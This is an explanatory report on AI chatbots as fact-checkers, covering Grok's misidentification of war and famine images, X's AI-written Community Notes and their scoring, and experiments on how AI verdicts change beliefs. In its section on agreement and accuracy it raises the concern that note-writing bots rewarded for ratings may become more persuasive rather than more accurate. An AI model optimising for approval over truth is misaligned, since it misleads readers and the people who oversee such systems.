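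Many of the other errors arose because the chatbot could not verify an image. In Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content*, Alex Mahadevan, director of the media literacy project MediaWise, explains that Grok guesses what a picture shows, partly from the words of the question, rather than examining it as a human investigator would. For example, when users asked in English about an AI-generated video of many missiles falling silently, Grok wrongly called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and supplied a date. When asked in Arabic, it wrongly linked the same video to Gaza.

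Some chatbots have succeeded where Grok failed. In September 2026, someone altered a photograph of President Trump's White House dinner for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Grok repeatedly called the picture authentic, ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Microsoft's Copilot answered that the evidence was insufficient, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026).

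A question can also mislead a chatbot by assuming something false. In its answer about the cargo planes, Grok explained that landing with the transponder off suggested "a secretive operation", but the landing had not happened. Other questions require information that the image doesn't contain. AAP FactCheck's *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* reports that a user asked Grok what year some photographs of a malnourished child were from, and it answered 2016. A journalist had taken them in Gaza in July 2025. Such a picture may not show when it was taken, but the question invited Grok to name a year. Mahadevan recommends asking a chatbot to describe only what is visible, read any signs and list what would need confirming elsewhere.

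Wrong answers can then spread as people cite them as evidence. After the Minab strike, social media users accused the Spanish broadcaster RTVE of publishing a fake image of the damage, citing Grok's mistaken reply that the image was old. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* quotes RTVE's fact-checkers, who found that Grok persisted in its error for hours and accepted unsupported posts from disinformation accounts. The reports show people using Grok's replies as proof, which adds to the posts Grok may find the next time somebody asks, but they do not show Grok using one of its own earlier replies as a source.

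Correcting a chatbot does not reliably stop it from repeating an error. In August 2025, Grok misidentified a photograph of a starving girl in Gaza as a picture from Yemen. It eventually admitted the mistake, then repeated it in answer to other questions the next day, according to *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025). Asking a second chatbot would not necessarily have helped. Le Chat, made by the French company Mistral, also placed the photograph in Yemen. A photographer for the news agency AFP had taken the picture, and Mistral had an agreement allowing it to train Le Chat partly on AFP's articles.

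### Fakes certified as real

A chatbot can mistake fake content for real or real content for fake. Making it quicker to label content fake reduces the first error but increases the second. A tool that rejected every war video, for example, would catch every fabrication but would also label all genuine eyewitness footage fake.

Most entries on Full Fact's list are either fakes that a chatbot said were real or real footage with a false caption. Only a few involve a chatbot wrongly dismissing footage, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro claimed that a video of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated. This imbalance is partly because Full Fact built its test around false or misleading content, which gives a chatbot few opportunities to reject something accurate.

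When a chatbot calls a fake video real, it misleads the people who believe it, and the video may also harm the people it depicts. According to a list published by Full Fact, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok identified as real AI-generated videos of large crowds of Muslims praying in London streets, and Grok made the same mistake with an AI-generated video of a small boat crossing the English Channel. Both subjects are politically charged in Britain, although the list does not link these answers to any specific harm.

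False confirmation is especially dangerous during a military conflict. In May 2025, during fighting between India and Pakistan, a deepfake video showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Chandra reports that Grok found "no evidence suggesting it is AI-generated", but the digital forensics expert Hany Farid confirmed that it was a deepfake. During the same conflict, Grok misidentified a woman photographed with two film celebrities and a journalist as a YouTuber arrested on suspicion of spying for Pakistan. The photograph was real, but Grok's answer falsely linked everyone in it to an espionage case.

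Fake evidence of an atrocity can also harm its real victims. In April 2026, a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran as evidence of the Iranian government's massacre of protesters that January. Alimardani and Rigot argue in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (2026) that when journalists exposed the fake, the government gained a reason to dismiss genuine records of the killings. They do not report that a chatbot endorsed the image, but an endorsement would have helped it spread and made its exposure more useful to the government.

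### Real images dismissed as fake

When Grok placed real images in the wrong country or year, it made honest publishers look like liars. Users turned on at least five of them:

| Who published the image | Grok's answer | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Aymeric Caron, French MP, August 2025 | Yemen, 2018 | Gaza City, August 2025 |
| *Libération*, French newspaper, July 2025 | Yemen, 2016 | Gaza, July 2025 |
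| RTVE, Spanish broadcaster, 2026 | Kabul, 2021 | Minab, February 2026 |
| EFE, Spanish news agency, 2026 | Kabul, an old clip | Minab, February 2026 |
| ZDF, German broadcaster, 2026 | Peshawar, 2014 | Minab, February 2026 |

Caron, a French MP, posted a photograph of Mariam Dawwas, a starving nine-year-old girl in Gaza. Her mother told AFP that Mariam's weight had fallen from 25 kilograms to nine. Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, wrongly identified the girl as Amal Hussain, a Yemeni girl whom a *New York Times* photographer had photographed in 2018. Users then accused Caron, who supports the Palestinians, of spreading disinformation about the war. He called Grok a "dangerous tool for misinformation", according to Brussels Signal's *French MP slams Musk’s AI Grok for ‘spreading fake news’* (2025).

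Lusa (2025) reported that readers accused *Libération* of using an old stock photograph after it put a picture of another starving child on its front page. The German broadcaster DW found a third case, in which Grok said a picture of a girl begging for food was from Iraq in 2014. An Associated Press photographer had taken it in Gaza City on 26 July 2025, according to EBU's *The Gaza hunger crisis*. Three similar mistakes in a few weeks suggest that Grok was matching pictures of hungry children to well-known photographs of earlier famines and wars, though none of the reports establishes this.

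The accusations over Minab followed the same course. CIMPLE Explorer (2026), a database of fact-checks, records that the German fact-checker Correctiv investigated the claim that ZDF had passed off footage from Peshawar as new and found it false. DW also compared the footage with video from Peshawar and found that the two looked entirely different.

EFE's journalists received a great deal of abuse after their professional committee complained about Grok's mistake. According to a column in the Catalan newspaper Ara, *Iranian citizens protest in Tehran against the bombings* (2026), the false verdict kept circulating, while the correction did not go viral. A publisher with its own fact-checkers can at least answer such a charge in public, but most people who film an attack on a phone have no way to do so.

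After the Minab strike, Iran's foreign minister posted an authentic photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves. Some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad called it AI-generated, and Factnameh found that Grok told users the graves were in Jakarta, Indonesia. Alimardani and Rigot write that the victims of the strike then had to prove that the deaths and their own grief were real.

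## Human review before a machine's verdict is published

Nobody reviewed Grok's answers about the Minab footage before users read them. In other systems, software prepares the work and people make the decision. On X, bots draft corrections for Community Notes, and volunteers' ratings determine which ones appear. In fact-checking organisations, software finds claims and looks up earlier checks, while journalists write the verdicts. Human review on X stops some confident errors, but it takes hours, and most of the posts people ask about never get a visible correction.

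### How a bot drafts a note

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot in which volunteers wrote and rated the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Since September 2025, members of the public have also been able to run bots that write notes. X labels these notes as AI-generated when it shows them to raters.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, explain the rules that X's Community Notes team set for bots that write notes. A new bot must submit 50 trial notes, which X checks for working links, abuse and similarity to notes that raters have liked. It then receives lists of posts that users have questioned, either by pressing a request button or by asking Grok whether the posts are true. The more often raters approve a bot's notes, the more it may write,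 up to 500 a day.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built one of these bots and published its steps:

1. The program takes a post from X's list, along with any images or video thumbnails.
2. Grok 4 Fast searches the web and X for evidence, with instructions to include sources from across the political spectrum.
3. GPT-5 mini decides whether the post needs a note. It turned down 29.0% of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and 6.9% because there was too little evidence.
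4. GPT-5 mini writes the note.
5. The program checks the links, the length and a predicted rating, then submits the note.

X runs its own larger bot, the Community Writer, which drafts notes with two versions of Grok. Other models then discard weak drafts. One compares screenshots of the post and the cited page, so that a note calling a picture old has to link to a page showing the same picture. The bot also deletes notes that get poor early ratings.

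### How the ratings decide

Raters mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describes X's core scoring model, which predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average, i_u is how generous the rater usually is, f_u is the rater's viewpoint, f_n is the note's viewpoint, and i_n is the note's helpfulness after the model accounts for people's tendency to like notes from their own side. The model infers viewpoints from past ratings, and they largely match the political left and right. To appear, a note must have an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass several other checks.

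Suppose each rater has a viewpoint of +1 or −1 and would give an average note 0.3. Note A gets "helpful" from 80% of the raters on each side and "not helpful" from the rest, so its i_n is 0.5 and its f_n is 0. Note B gets "helpful" from all 90 raters on one side and "not helpful" from all ten on the other, so its i_n is 0.2 and its f_n is 0.5. Note A can appear and Note B stays hidden, even though Note B has the higher approval (90% against 80%).

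The model also lowers the score of notes with few ratings:

i_n = r × k / (k + 8.97)

In this formula, k is the number of ratings and r is how far they exceed, on average, what the other terms predict. Note A has an r of 0.5 and needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40, while a note with an r of 0.7 needs only 12. The formula makes it harder for a few friends to get a note published, but it also holds back good notes that few people see. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had failed only the 0.40 threshold and found that a third would pass if they kept getting ratings as good as those they already had. Since late 2025, X has also used a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

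### Why counts of AI notes differ

Several groups have counted how many notes come from bots. Columbia University's Tow Center analysed the programme's first weeks for CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). The news site Indicator has published counts since December 2025. Purnell's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) evaluates seven months of data for R Street, an American think tank that opposes stricter regulation of content moderation.

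| Count | Period | What it measured | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tow Center | Autumn 2025 | Visible notes per day, eight accounts | 5–10% |
| Indicator | December 2025 | Helpful notes | 11% |
| Indicator | Early January 2026 | Helpful notes | About 18% |
| R Street | September 2025 to March 2026 | All notes written | 7.4% |
| R Street | September 2025 to March 2026 | Helpful notes | 13.9% |
| Indicator | Early May 2026 | Visible notes, eight accounts | 50.3% |
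| Miller and colleagues | June 2026 | Helpful notes, X's own bot only | 52% |

"Helpful" and "visible" mean nearly the same thing here, because X shows a note publicly only after it reaches helpful status. AI notes make up a smaller share of all notes written than of visible notes, because raters approved them more often than human ones.

Timing explains most of the remaining difference. Bots wrote 93 notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026, so R Street's average includes months when the bots had barely started. R Street's monthly figures fit the other early counts well. If human notes had succeeded at their seven-month average rate every month, AI's share of helpful notes would have been about 5% in October, 7% in November, 12% in December and 19% in January.

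The share of notes written by bots did jump later, from 12.7% for all bots together in March 2026 to 41% for X's own bot alone in June. Indicator described the eight leading accounts in May as anonymous. They may have had fewer than eight operators, since Miller and colleagues say that X runs its bot through several accounts.

### How AI notes compare with human ones

The two most detailed comparisons seem to contradict each other:

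| | Purnell | Li and Bakker |
|---|---|---|
| AI notes | 31,464 | 1,614 |
| Human notes | 392,451 | 1,332 |
| Posts compared | Whatever each writer chose | Posts covered by one bot |
| AI notes shown | 18.0% | 13.1% |
| Human notes shown | 8.9% | 18.0% |

Purnell compared bot and human notes written on different posts. Bots mostly see posts that users have already questioned, and their quotas reward them for choosing ones where a note is likely to succeed. Volunteers can write about anything, including obscure spam that few raters will see. The human group may also include automated accounts, because Purnell counted every account outside X's official bot programme as a person. The Tow Center found one account outside the programme that had written more than 50,000 notes in a year, all warning about deceptive websites.

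Li and Bakker compare human and AI notes on the same posts, but their comparison puts the bot at a disadvantage. During their test, from November 2025 to January 2026, X gave posts to bots only after enough users had flagged them. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The typical human note received 51 ratings and the typical AI note 22, and the scoring formula penalises notes with few ratings.

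To correct for this, the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher than the human notes, at 0.21 against 0.18. Raters who judged an AI note and a human note on the same post usually gave both the same rating. They preferred the AI note in 15.8% of comparisons and the human one in 13.2%. Raters therefore liked the bot's notes at least as much as the human ones, but the choice of posts probably explains much of Purnell's two-to-one advantage.

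Both studies found that bots often correct posts that don't need correcting. In Purnell's data, "note not needed" was the most common complaint in unfavourable ratings of AI notes, at 50.6%, compared with 42.4% for human notes. Some bots fact-checked jokes, and one established that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, although the post was about the discussion there.

Purnell found little difference in speed. AI notes took a median of 6.0 hours to get a first decision from raters, and human notes took 6.3 hours. This measure starts at submission, so it leaves out the time bots spend waiting for users to flag a post. X has since given bots with good records earlier access to posts. In June 2026, when X's bot and another writer both proposed notes on a post, the bot was first 60% of the time.

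### Agreement and accuracy

Raters judge whether a note is helpful, which depends on its tone, relevance and sources as well as its accuracy. In Purnell's data, raters called the note incorrect in about 32% of unfavourable ratings, for both AI and human notes. AI notes did better on tone, with raters calling them argumentative or biased in 21% of unfavourable ratings, compared with 33% for human notes.

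Helpful notes can still be very accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Volunteers wrote those notes before X allowed bots to write them, and vaccines have plenty of authoritative sources, so the figure may not apply to AI notes on a war or an election.

Bots also make ratings a less reliable guide to accuracy. X trained one of its bot's models on notes that people had found helpful, and it gives higher quotas to bots whose notes get good ratings. A developer can raise a bot's score by making its notes more accurate or more persuasive, and the ratings don't show which. Fact-checkers would need to check a random sample of published AI notes to find out.

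Human review catches some plain errors. One bot wrote in a note that an incident in September 2025 had happened after Donald Trump's presidency ended, apparently without accounting for his second term. Raters kept the note from appearing, according to CJR.

An unapproved draft can still mislead people, because contributors can see it. In October 2025, the broadcaster MSNBC posted video of large crowds at a "No Kings" protest in Boston. A bot called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note that wrongly dated the footage to 2017. The note never won approval, but screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it, which he later deleted. MSNBC faced public accusations of manipulation, much as RTVE and ZDF did after Grok's mistakes about Minab.

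Raters can also block accurate notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) fed simulated ratings into X's published algorithm and found that a small group of bad raters could easily stop helpful notes from appearing. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% was enough to do this. The requirement for agreement that makes it hard for one side to publish a note alone also gives each side considerable power to block one.

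### Hidden and late notes

Only about 9% of notes appear. In Purnell's study, 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes still had the status "Needs More Ratings". Some had too few ratings, and others had support from only one side.

Purnell estimates that fully reviewing 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings would make about 6,193 more notes visible, more than doubling the total. This is probably too optimistic because it relies on those notes being as good as the ones with enough ratings. Raters choose what to rate and may skip notes they find pointless.

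Posts that people doubt often get no note. Wack and Warren looked up 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about in early 2026. Nobody had written a note on 84.4% of them, and only 968, or 3.3%, had a visible one. Readers therefore can't take a missing note as a sign that a post is true. Every AI note in Purnell's data classified its post as misleading, so the bots were adding only corrections.

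When a note does appear, it is usually late. In Wack and Warren's sample, the median visible note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Laprevotte cites an average delay of 26 hours after the post. He also cites earlier research in which about 80% of a post's engagement, such as likes and reposts, came before the note. The delay matters because notes slow a post's spread. In one study cited by Miller and colleagues, reposts dropped 46% after a note appeared.

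Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger than those of several notes that X has already published. In a replay of past data, this rule added 35,945 notes, which a separate sample of raters liked about as much as the notes that only X's system had published. Notes that both systems published appeared a median of only 0.9 hours earlier under the proposed rule, so most of the delay remained.

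X has also tried having people improve AI drafts before they appear. In Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026, Grok writes a draft, raters suggest changes and Grok revises it. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found that the revisions raised helpfulness scores. But only 1.8% of these notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones.

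A shortage of raters is one likely reason. The median collaborative note had five raters, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second. Asking people for more detailed help therefore improved the drafts but made the shortage worse. The notes may also have dealt with harder posts, since about three-quarters of those posts had no other note.

### Whether Grok drives volunteers away

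Human review depends on unpaid volunteers, and a quick answer from Grok may make their work seem unnecessary. In a working paper described by Indicator, Zhou and Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch on X in March 2025 to project participation without it. Over the next three months, requests for notes, active contributors, notes written and ratings all fell significantly below the projection.

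With this design, anything else that changed in the spring of 2025 would look like an effect of Grok. Three months is also a short time in which to establish a trend, and news events make participation rise and fall. Renault and colleagues saw a substantial drop in proposed notes at the same time, but caution that their data do not show that Grok caused it. They suggest that chatbots may be replacing Community Notes for some users, which is plausible but unproven.

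Bobek and colleagues studied 69,157 posts that people asked Grok about between March and May 2025. Only 4.9% of them received any note. For 85.7% of the posts that got a visible note, someone had asked Grok first. Grok took a median of 2.7 minutes to reply, while the first helpful note appeared a median of 21 hours after the post. But the median Grok reply had only 44 views, while X shows a helpful note to everyone who sees the post.

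After adjusting for a post's popularity and other features, the team found no significant link between the number of questions to Grok and the chance of a note request or a helpful note. They conclude that the systems run largely in parallel. This does not contradict Zhou and Hou, because if Grok led volunteers to leave the programme, notes would become rarer on every post, and a comparison between posts would not show the decline.

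The two systems have become more closely connected since then. X now uses people's questions to Grok to help decide which posts to send to note-writing bots, and its own bot uses Grok to write notes. People also use Grok's answers as evidence, and 2.6% of the human-written notes in Li and Bakker's study linked to Grok on X. Grok also cites notes, as it did with the fake video of Tel Aviv's airport. An error could therefore pass from Grok into a note and back to Grok, and appear to have been confirmed.

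AI writers could also discourage volunteers. Laprevotte cites research showing that people whose first note appears are much more likely to write another, so fewer may continue if bots' notes appear instead of theirs. Purnell found no sign that AI writers had displaced people up to March 2026, as humans wrote a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month.

Later figures are less reassuring. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of helpful notes rose 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. If X's bot still wrote 52% of them, as it had in June, everyone else together wrote about 11% fewer than before the bots arrived. The programme would then depend more on X's own software and less on its volunteers. Volunteers' ratings would still decide which notes appeared, and bots can't replace those ratings under the current rules.

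### Tools for professional fact-checkers

Fact-checking organisations usually give software a smaller role. Full Fact, for example, has built tools that scan news and social media for statements worth checking and flag repetitions of claims it has already checked. A journalist then decides whether the match is right, does any new research and writes the verdict. ClaimBuster divided the work similarly. The experiment by DeVerna and colleagues showed that LLMs are well suited to the matching step.

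A journalist is still needed because similarly worded claims can require different verdicts. For example, PolitiFact rated Sara Jacobs's claim about the cost of shutdowns True, but that rating would not apply to a claim that the whole loss was permanent.

Even an accurate matching tool can produce mostly false alarms. A tool might scan 30,000 sentences a day, of which 30 repeat a claim that somebody has already checked. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly matches 1% of the rest, it will send the journalist 27 correct matches and about 300 wrong ones. Publishing the matches automatically would show readers all the wrong ones, but the journalist can dismiss most of those quickly and would otherwise have to read all 30,000 sentences.

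This kind of review protects readers from the tool's false alarms, but the journalist never sees the three repeated claims that the tool missed. An organisation that relies on such a tool should therefore have somebody read a random sample of the sentences the tool did not flag, especially for languages and subjects on which it has had little testing.

A Community Notes volunteer on X can rate a note without opening its sources, but a professional fact-checker who writes a verdict has to examine the evidence and take responsibility for the result. Software that finds claims and earlier fact-checks shortens only part of the fact-checker's work.

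## What machine verdicts do to people's beliefs

In experiments, people's beliefs usually move towards an AI fact-checker's verdict, even when it is wrong. The first large experiment found no overall benefit, largely because the chatbot confirmed so few true headlines. Later experiments with more accurate models found clear gains. These experiments tested recruited participants over a few months at most, and nobody has measured how chatbots' verdicts have changed the beliefs of a whole population.

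### ChatGPT 3.5 and 40 headlines

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others whether they would share it. A control group saw only the headlines. A second group also saw ChatGPT 3.5's assessment of each one, a third group could click a button to reveal it, and a fourth group saw a fact-check written by a person.

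The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false headlines they believe. Someone who believes 12 of the 20 true headlines and 6 of the 20 false ones has a discernment of 60% − 30%, or 30 percentage points. A fact-checker that lowered belief in true and false headlines by the same number of percentage points would leave discernment unchanged.

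| Fact-check | Change in discernment when judging accuracy | Change in discernment when deciding what to share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, always shown | −4.5 points | −0.4 points |
| ChatGPT, shown on request | −0.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Human, always shown | +18.1 points | +9.0 points |

Only the human fact-checks had a statistically significant effect. ChatGPT rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines and expressed doubt about the other 2. But it confirmed only 3 of the 20 true headlines, called 4 false and expressed doubt about 13.

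ChatGPT's mistakes influenced people. Belief in the four true headlines that it called false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in the two false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. Averaged over all 20 headlines of each kind, the first change lowered discernment by about 2.6 points and the second by about 0.9. Together they account for most of the 4.5-point fall in discernment, although a fall of that size could be due to chance.

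### Why the human checks did better

The experiment compared human fact-checks that were always right with ChatGPT fact-checks that were right about half the time. A member of the research team wrote the human fact-checks, and each began by correctly stating whether the claim was true or false. ChatGPT gave a correct verdict on only 21 of the 40 headlines. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the data, puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%, counting "unsure" as wrong.

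ChatGPT was also weakest on true headlines, where fact-checks could help most. The human fact-checks raised belief in true headlines by 15.6 points but lowered belief in false ones by only about 2.4. Since correct "false" verdicts from people made little difference to these participants, there was little reason to expect ChatGPT's 18 to do much more.

The timing also weakens the comparison. The control group and both ChatGPT groups took part in March 2023. The team added the human checks a year later, at reviewers' request, and did not recruit a new control group. Some of the true stories may have become more familiar by then, though this is unlikely to explain the whole 18-point gain.

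The results for people who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answer are harder to interpret. When ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, those who looked at its answer were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who did not. They may have looked up stories they already found plausible and then ignored the answer, so the difference does not show that looking made them more gullible.

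### Experiments with newer models

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks from LLMs made participants' beliefs more accurate, with effects comparable to those in studies of professional fact-checkers. For scale, *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes a study of more than 14,000 Americans in which fact-checkers' warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28% relative to a control group.

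*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) compares how right and wrong verdicts affect trust in headlines. In two experiments with a total of 705 Americans, participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, then discussed each headline with a chatbot running GPT-5.1, which could search the web, and rated it again. The table shows the average change in trust.

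| Headline and chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True headline, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False headline, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False headline, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

These results probably look better than those for ChatGPT 3.5 mainly because the newer chatbots were more accurate. They labelled between 80% and 91% of true headlines correctly, compared with 15% in the earlier experiment. Wrong verdicts still influenced people, but there were far fewer of them. The newer chatbots also gave a clear label, cited sources and answered follow-up questions, whereas DeVerna's participants read a single fixed reply.

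DeVerna's team compared separate groups, while He and colleagues compared each person's ratings before and after a conversation with a chatbot and had no group that rated the headlines twice without one. Some of the change they measured may therefore have come from participants guessing what the researchers expected. The researchers had also told the chatbots to cite fact-checking sites where possible, and the false headlines came from such sites, so the chatbots had an advantage they would lack with new claims.

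### How accurate a checker must be to help

A fallible fact-checker can still improve people's beliefs on average. The condition is the same as the earlier one for deciding whether to answer or abstain, with changes in belief in place of points. If a right verdict improves belief by a and a wrong one worsens it by b, a checker that is right with probability p helps on average only if:

p > b / (a + b)

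In the first experiment by He's team, a correct verdict on a true headline raised trust in it by 0.93 points and a wrong one lowered it by 0.96. At those rates, a chatbot's verdicts would raise average trust in true headlines if more than 0.96 / (0.93 + 0.96), or 51%, of them were correct. A chatbot that was right about 90% of true headlines would raise trust in them by an average of 0.9 × 0.93 − 0.1 × 0.96, or 0.74 points. At 65%, the rough estimate given earlier for Grok's accuracy in 2025, the average gain would be 0.27 points, just over a third as much.

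For false headlines, the same calculation gives a break-even accuracy of 37%, because participants were less easily persuaded that a false headline was true. This difference is another reason to report accuracy separately for true and false claims.

A tool that passes the threshold is better than no verdict, but someone who would otherwise have read a professional fact-check could still be worse off. The rule also treats all errors as equally harmful, although a wrong verdict about an attack on a school can do much more damage than one about a politician's voting record.

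### Doubtful verdicts

The break-even rule leaves out verdicts such as "unsure", which can also change beliefs. In DeVerna's experiment, "unsure" verdicts from ChatGPT made people more likely to believe false headlines. In both experiments by He's team, "unverifiable" verdicts lowered trust in false headlines. They also lowered trust in true headlines in one experiment, but raised it slightly in the other.

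Wording may explain part of this conflict. ChatGPT 3.5 often wrote that a story was possible but that it had no information about whether the event had happened. A reader could take "possible" as mild support. The newer chatbots began their answers with the label "Unverifiable", which sounds more like a warning. DeVerna's result rests on only two false headlines, so it may be specific to those stories.

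In either case, an abstention can affect what people believe. A system that answers "unsure" to most true claims could make people doubt accurate news, even if it rarely states anything false. To find out whether abstention helps readers, developers need to measure beliefs after an "unsure" verdict as well as how many errors the system avoids.

### Political differences

People's politics can affect how they respond to a verdict, but the studies disagree about how much. CU Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* describes two experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. Participants saw posts about subjects such as vaccines and immigration, with a fact-check from an AI system, one from a person, or none. The researchers also varied whether the post seemed to come from a source with a good or poor reputation.

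The AI checks reduced belief in false news more than the human checks did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and relied more on the reputation of the news source. The paper's title goes further than this comparison supports, because responding equally to both kinds of check doesn't mean that neither works. The experiments also used news from 2020 and 2022, so they are weak evidence about how conservatives respond to the chatbots of 2026.

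By contrast, a study of 1,450 Republicans found that fact-checks reduced engagement with misleading posts, especially when the label attributed them to AI. LSE USAPP's *AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025) describes the study, which used a simulated social media feed with posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. The AI label may have had more effect because many Republicans distrust human fact-checkers. Hegemann, in a fuller report on the study, cites a 2019 survey in which 70% of Republicans said that fact-checkers tended to favour one side. Reduced engagement does not show that beliefs changed, since someone may decline to share a post while still thinking it is true.

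People's reactions can also depend on which chatbot did the fact-check. In the experiment by Renault's team, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them. Naming Perplexity produced no such split. Reactions to "AI" in general may therefore be a poor guide to reactions to a particular product, especially one people associate with a political figure such as Elon Musk.

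He and colleagues tested political bias more directly by building one left-leaning and one right-leaning chatbot. Each used news sources from its own side and was told to reflect that side's principles. Correct verdicts raised people's trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, even when the chatbot's politics differed from theirs. The clearest exception was that trust in true but unwelcome headlines rose less when the participant also saw the chatbot as politically distant.

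That result comes from an experiment that required everyone to use both chatbots. When participants in the second experiment could choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Political bias may therefore matter more by influencing which chatbot people choose than by making them resist its answers. The right-leaning chatbot was slightly less accurate, so its users would have received more wrong verdicts.

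How credible people find an answer is also related to their existing views. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had American adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change. Younger people, those who already knew ChatGPT and those who accepted the scientific consensus tended to find the material more credible. This is a correlation, but it suggests that climate verdicts may have the least influence on people who don't accept the consensus.

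### Conversation, explanations and evidence

A conversational style can make a chatbot's false information more convincing. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports an experiment at Penn State with 477 people who thought they were testing a health assistant. The chatbot gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants rated the information as more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

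The researchers also tested ways to make people more careful. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some could click a button to check the answer, and some had to click it before continuing. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Only people who clicked the button became more sceptical. When clicking was optional, nearly half of participants clicked, and they may have been more doubtful to begin with.

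In the break-even rule, a conversational style increases b, the harm from a wrong answer. It might also increase a, but this experiment could not show that because every answer was false. The ideal design would make people more likely to accept right verdicts and less likely to accept wrong ones.

Showing people the evidence behind a verdict may help them tell correct verdicts from wrong ones. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people review an AI system's verdicts on eight claims. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants could open two documents that the system had used, then decide whether to accept its verdict or do more research. They accepted 73% of the correct verdicts but also 36% of the wrong ones.

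The team compared a bare verdict and confidence percentage with two kinds of written explanation, one giving reasons for the verdict and the other giving reasons for the system's uncertainty. Neither explanation significantly changed how often people followed the system. This is useful to know because developers often add explanations hoping that readers will notice errors.

Participants opened all the evidence documents 83% of the time when they had no written explanation, but only 55% to 57% of the time when they had one. People may therefore read a clear explanation instead of the evidence it was meant to help them understand. This saves time when the explanation is accurate, but can keep them from noticing when it is wrong.

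Participants also accepted 63% of verdicts stated with high confidence, compared with 47% of those stated with low confidence. A poorly calibrated system that is overconfident when wrong can therefore make people more likely to accept its errors.

People outside the laboratory probably check sources less. In this study, the documents were one click away in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which people clicked on a chatbot's external links only 22% to 28% of the time. The study's participants also had no information about who had published the documents. Some treated the presence of statistics as a sign of reliability, which a propagandist could easily exploit.

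### Unaided skill after four weeks

Frequent use of a fact-checker could leave people better at spotting falsehoods or more dependent on help. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) studied this at the MIT Media Lab in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*. Sixty-seven people from the United States and Britain completed three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged whether four news items, each with a headline and an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items alone.

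| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same items, after discussing them with the chatbot | +21.3 points |
| New items at the end of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points |
| Items at the start of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points |

The immediate benefit was large. When participants started with the wrong answer, they changed it in 81% of conversations. This was partly because the chatbot was reliable on these items. Before the study, the researchers had removed the six out of 55 that it misjudged.

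The 15.3-point fall is less certain evidence that chatbots damage people's skills. It compares new items judged just after using the chatbot in week 4 with those judged just after using it in week 0, though MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a decline from before the study began. Participants may have been tired when they judged these items, or still in the habit of waiting for help.

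Accuracy at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting skill, because participants had not yet used the chatbot in that session. It was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. The study therefore provides little evidence that participants learned to detect fakes, and only weak evidence of a lasting decline in their ability.

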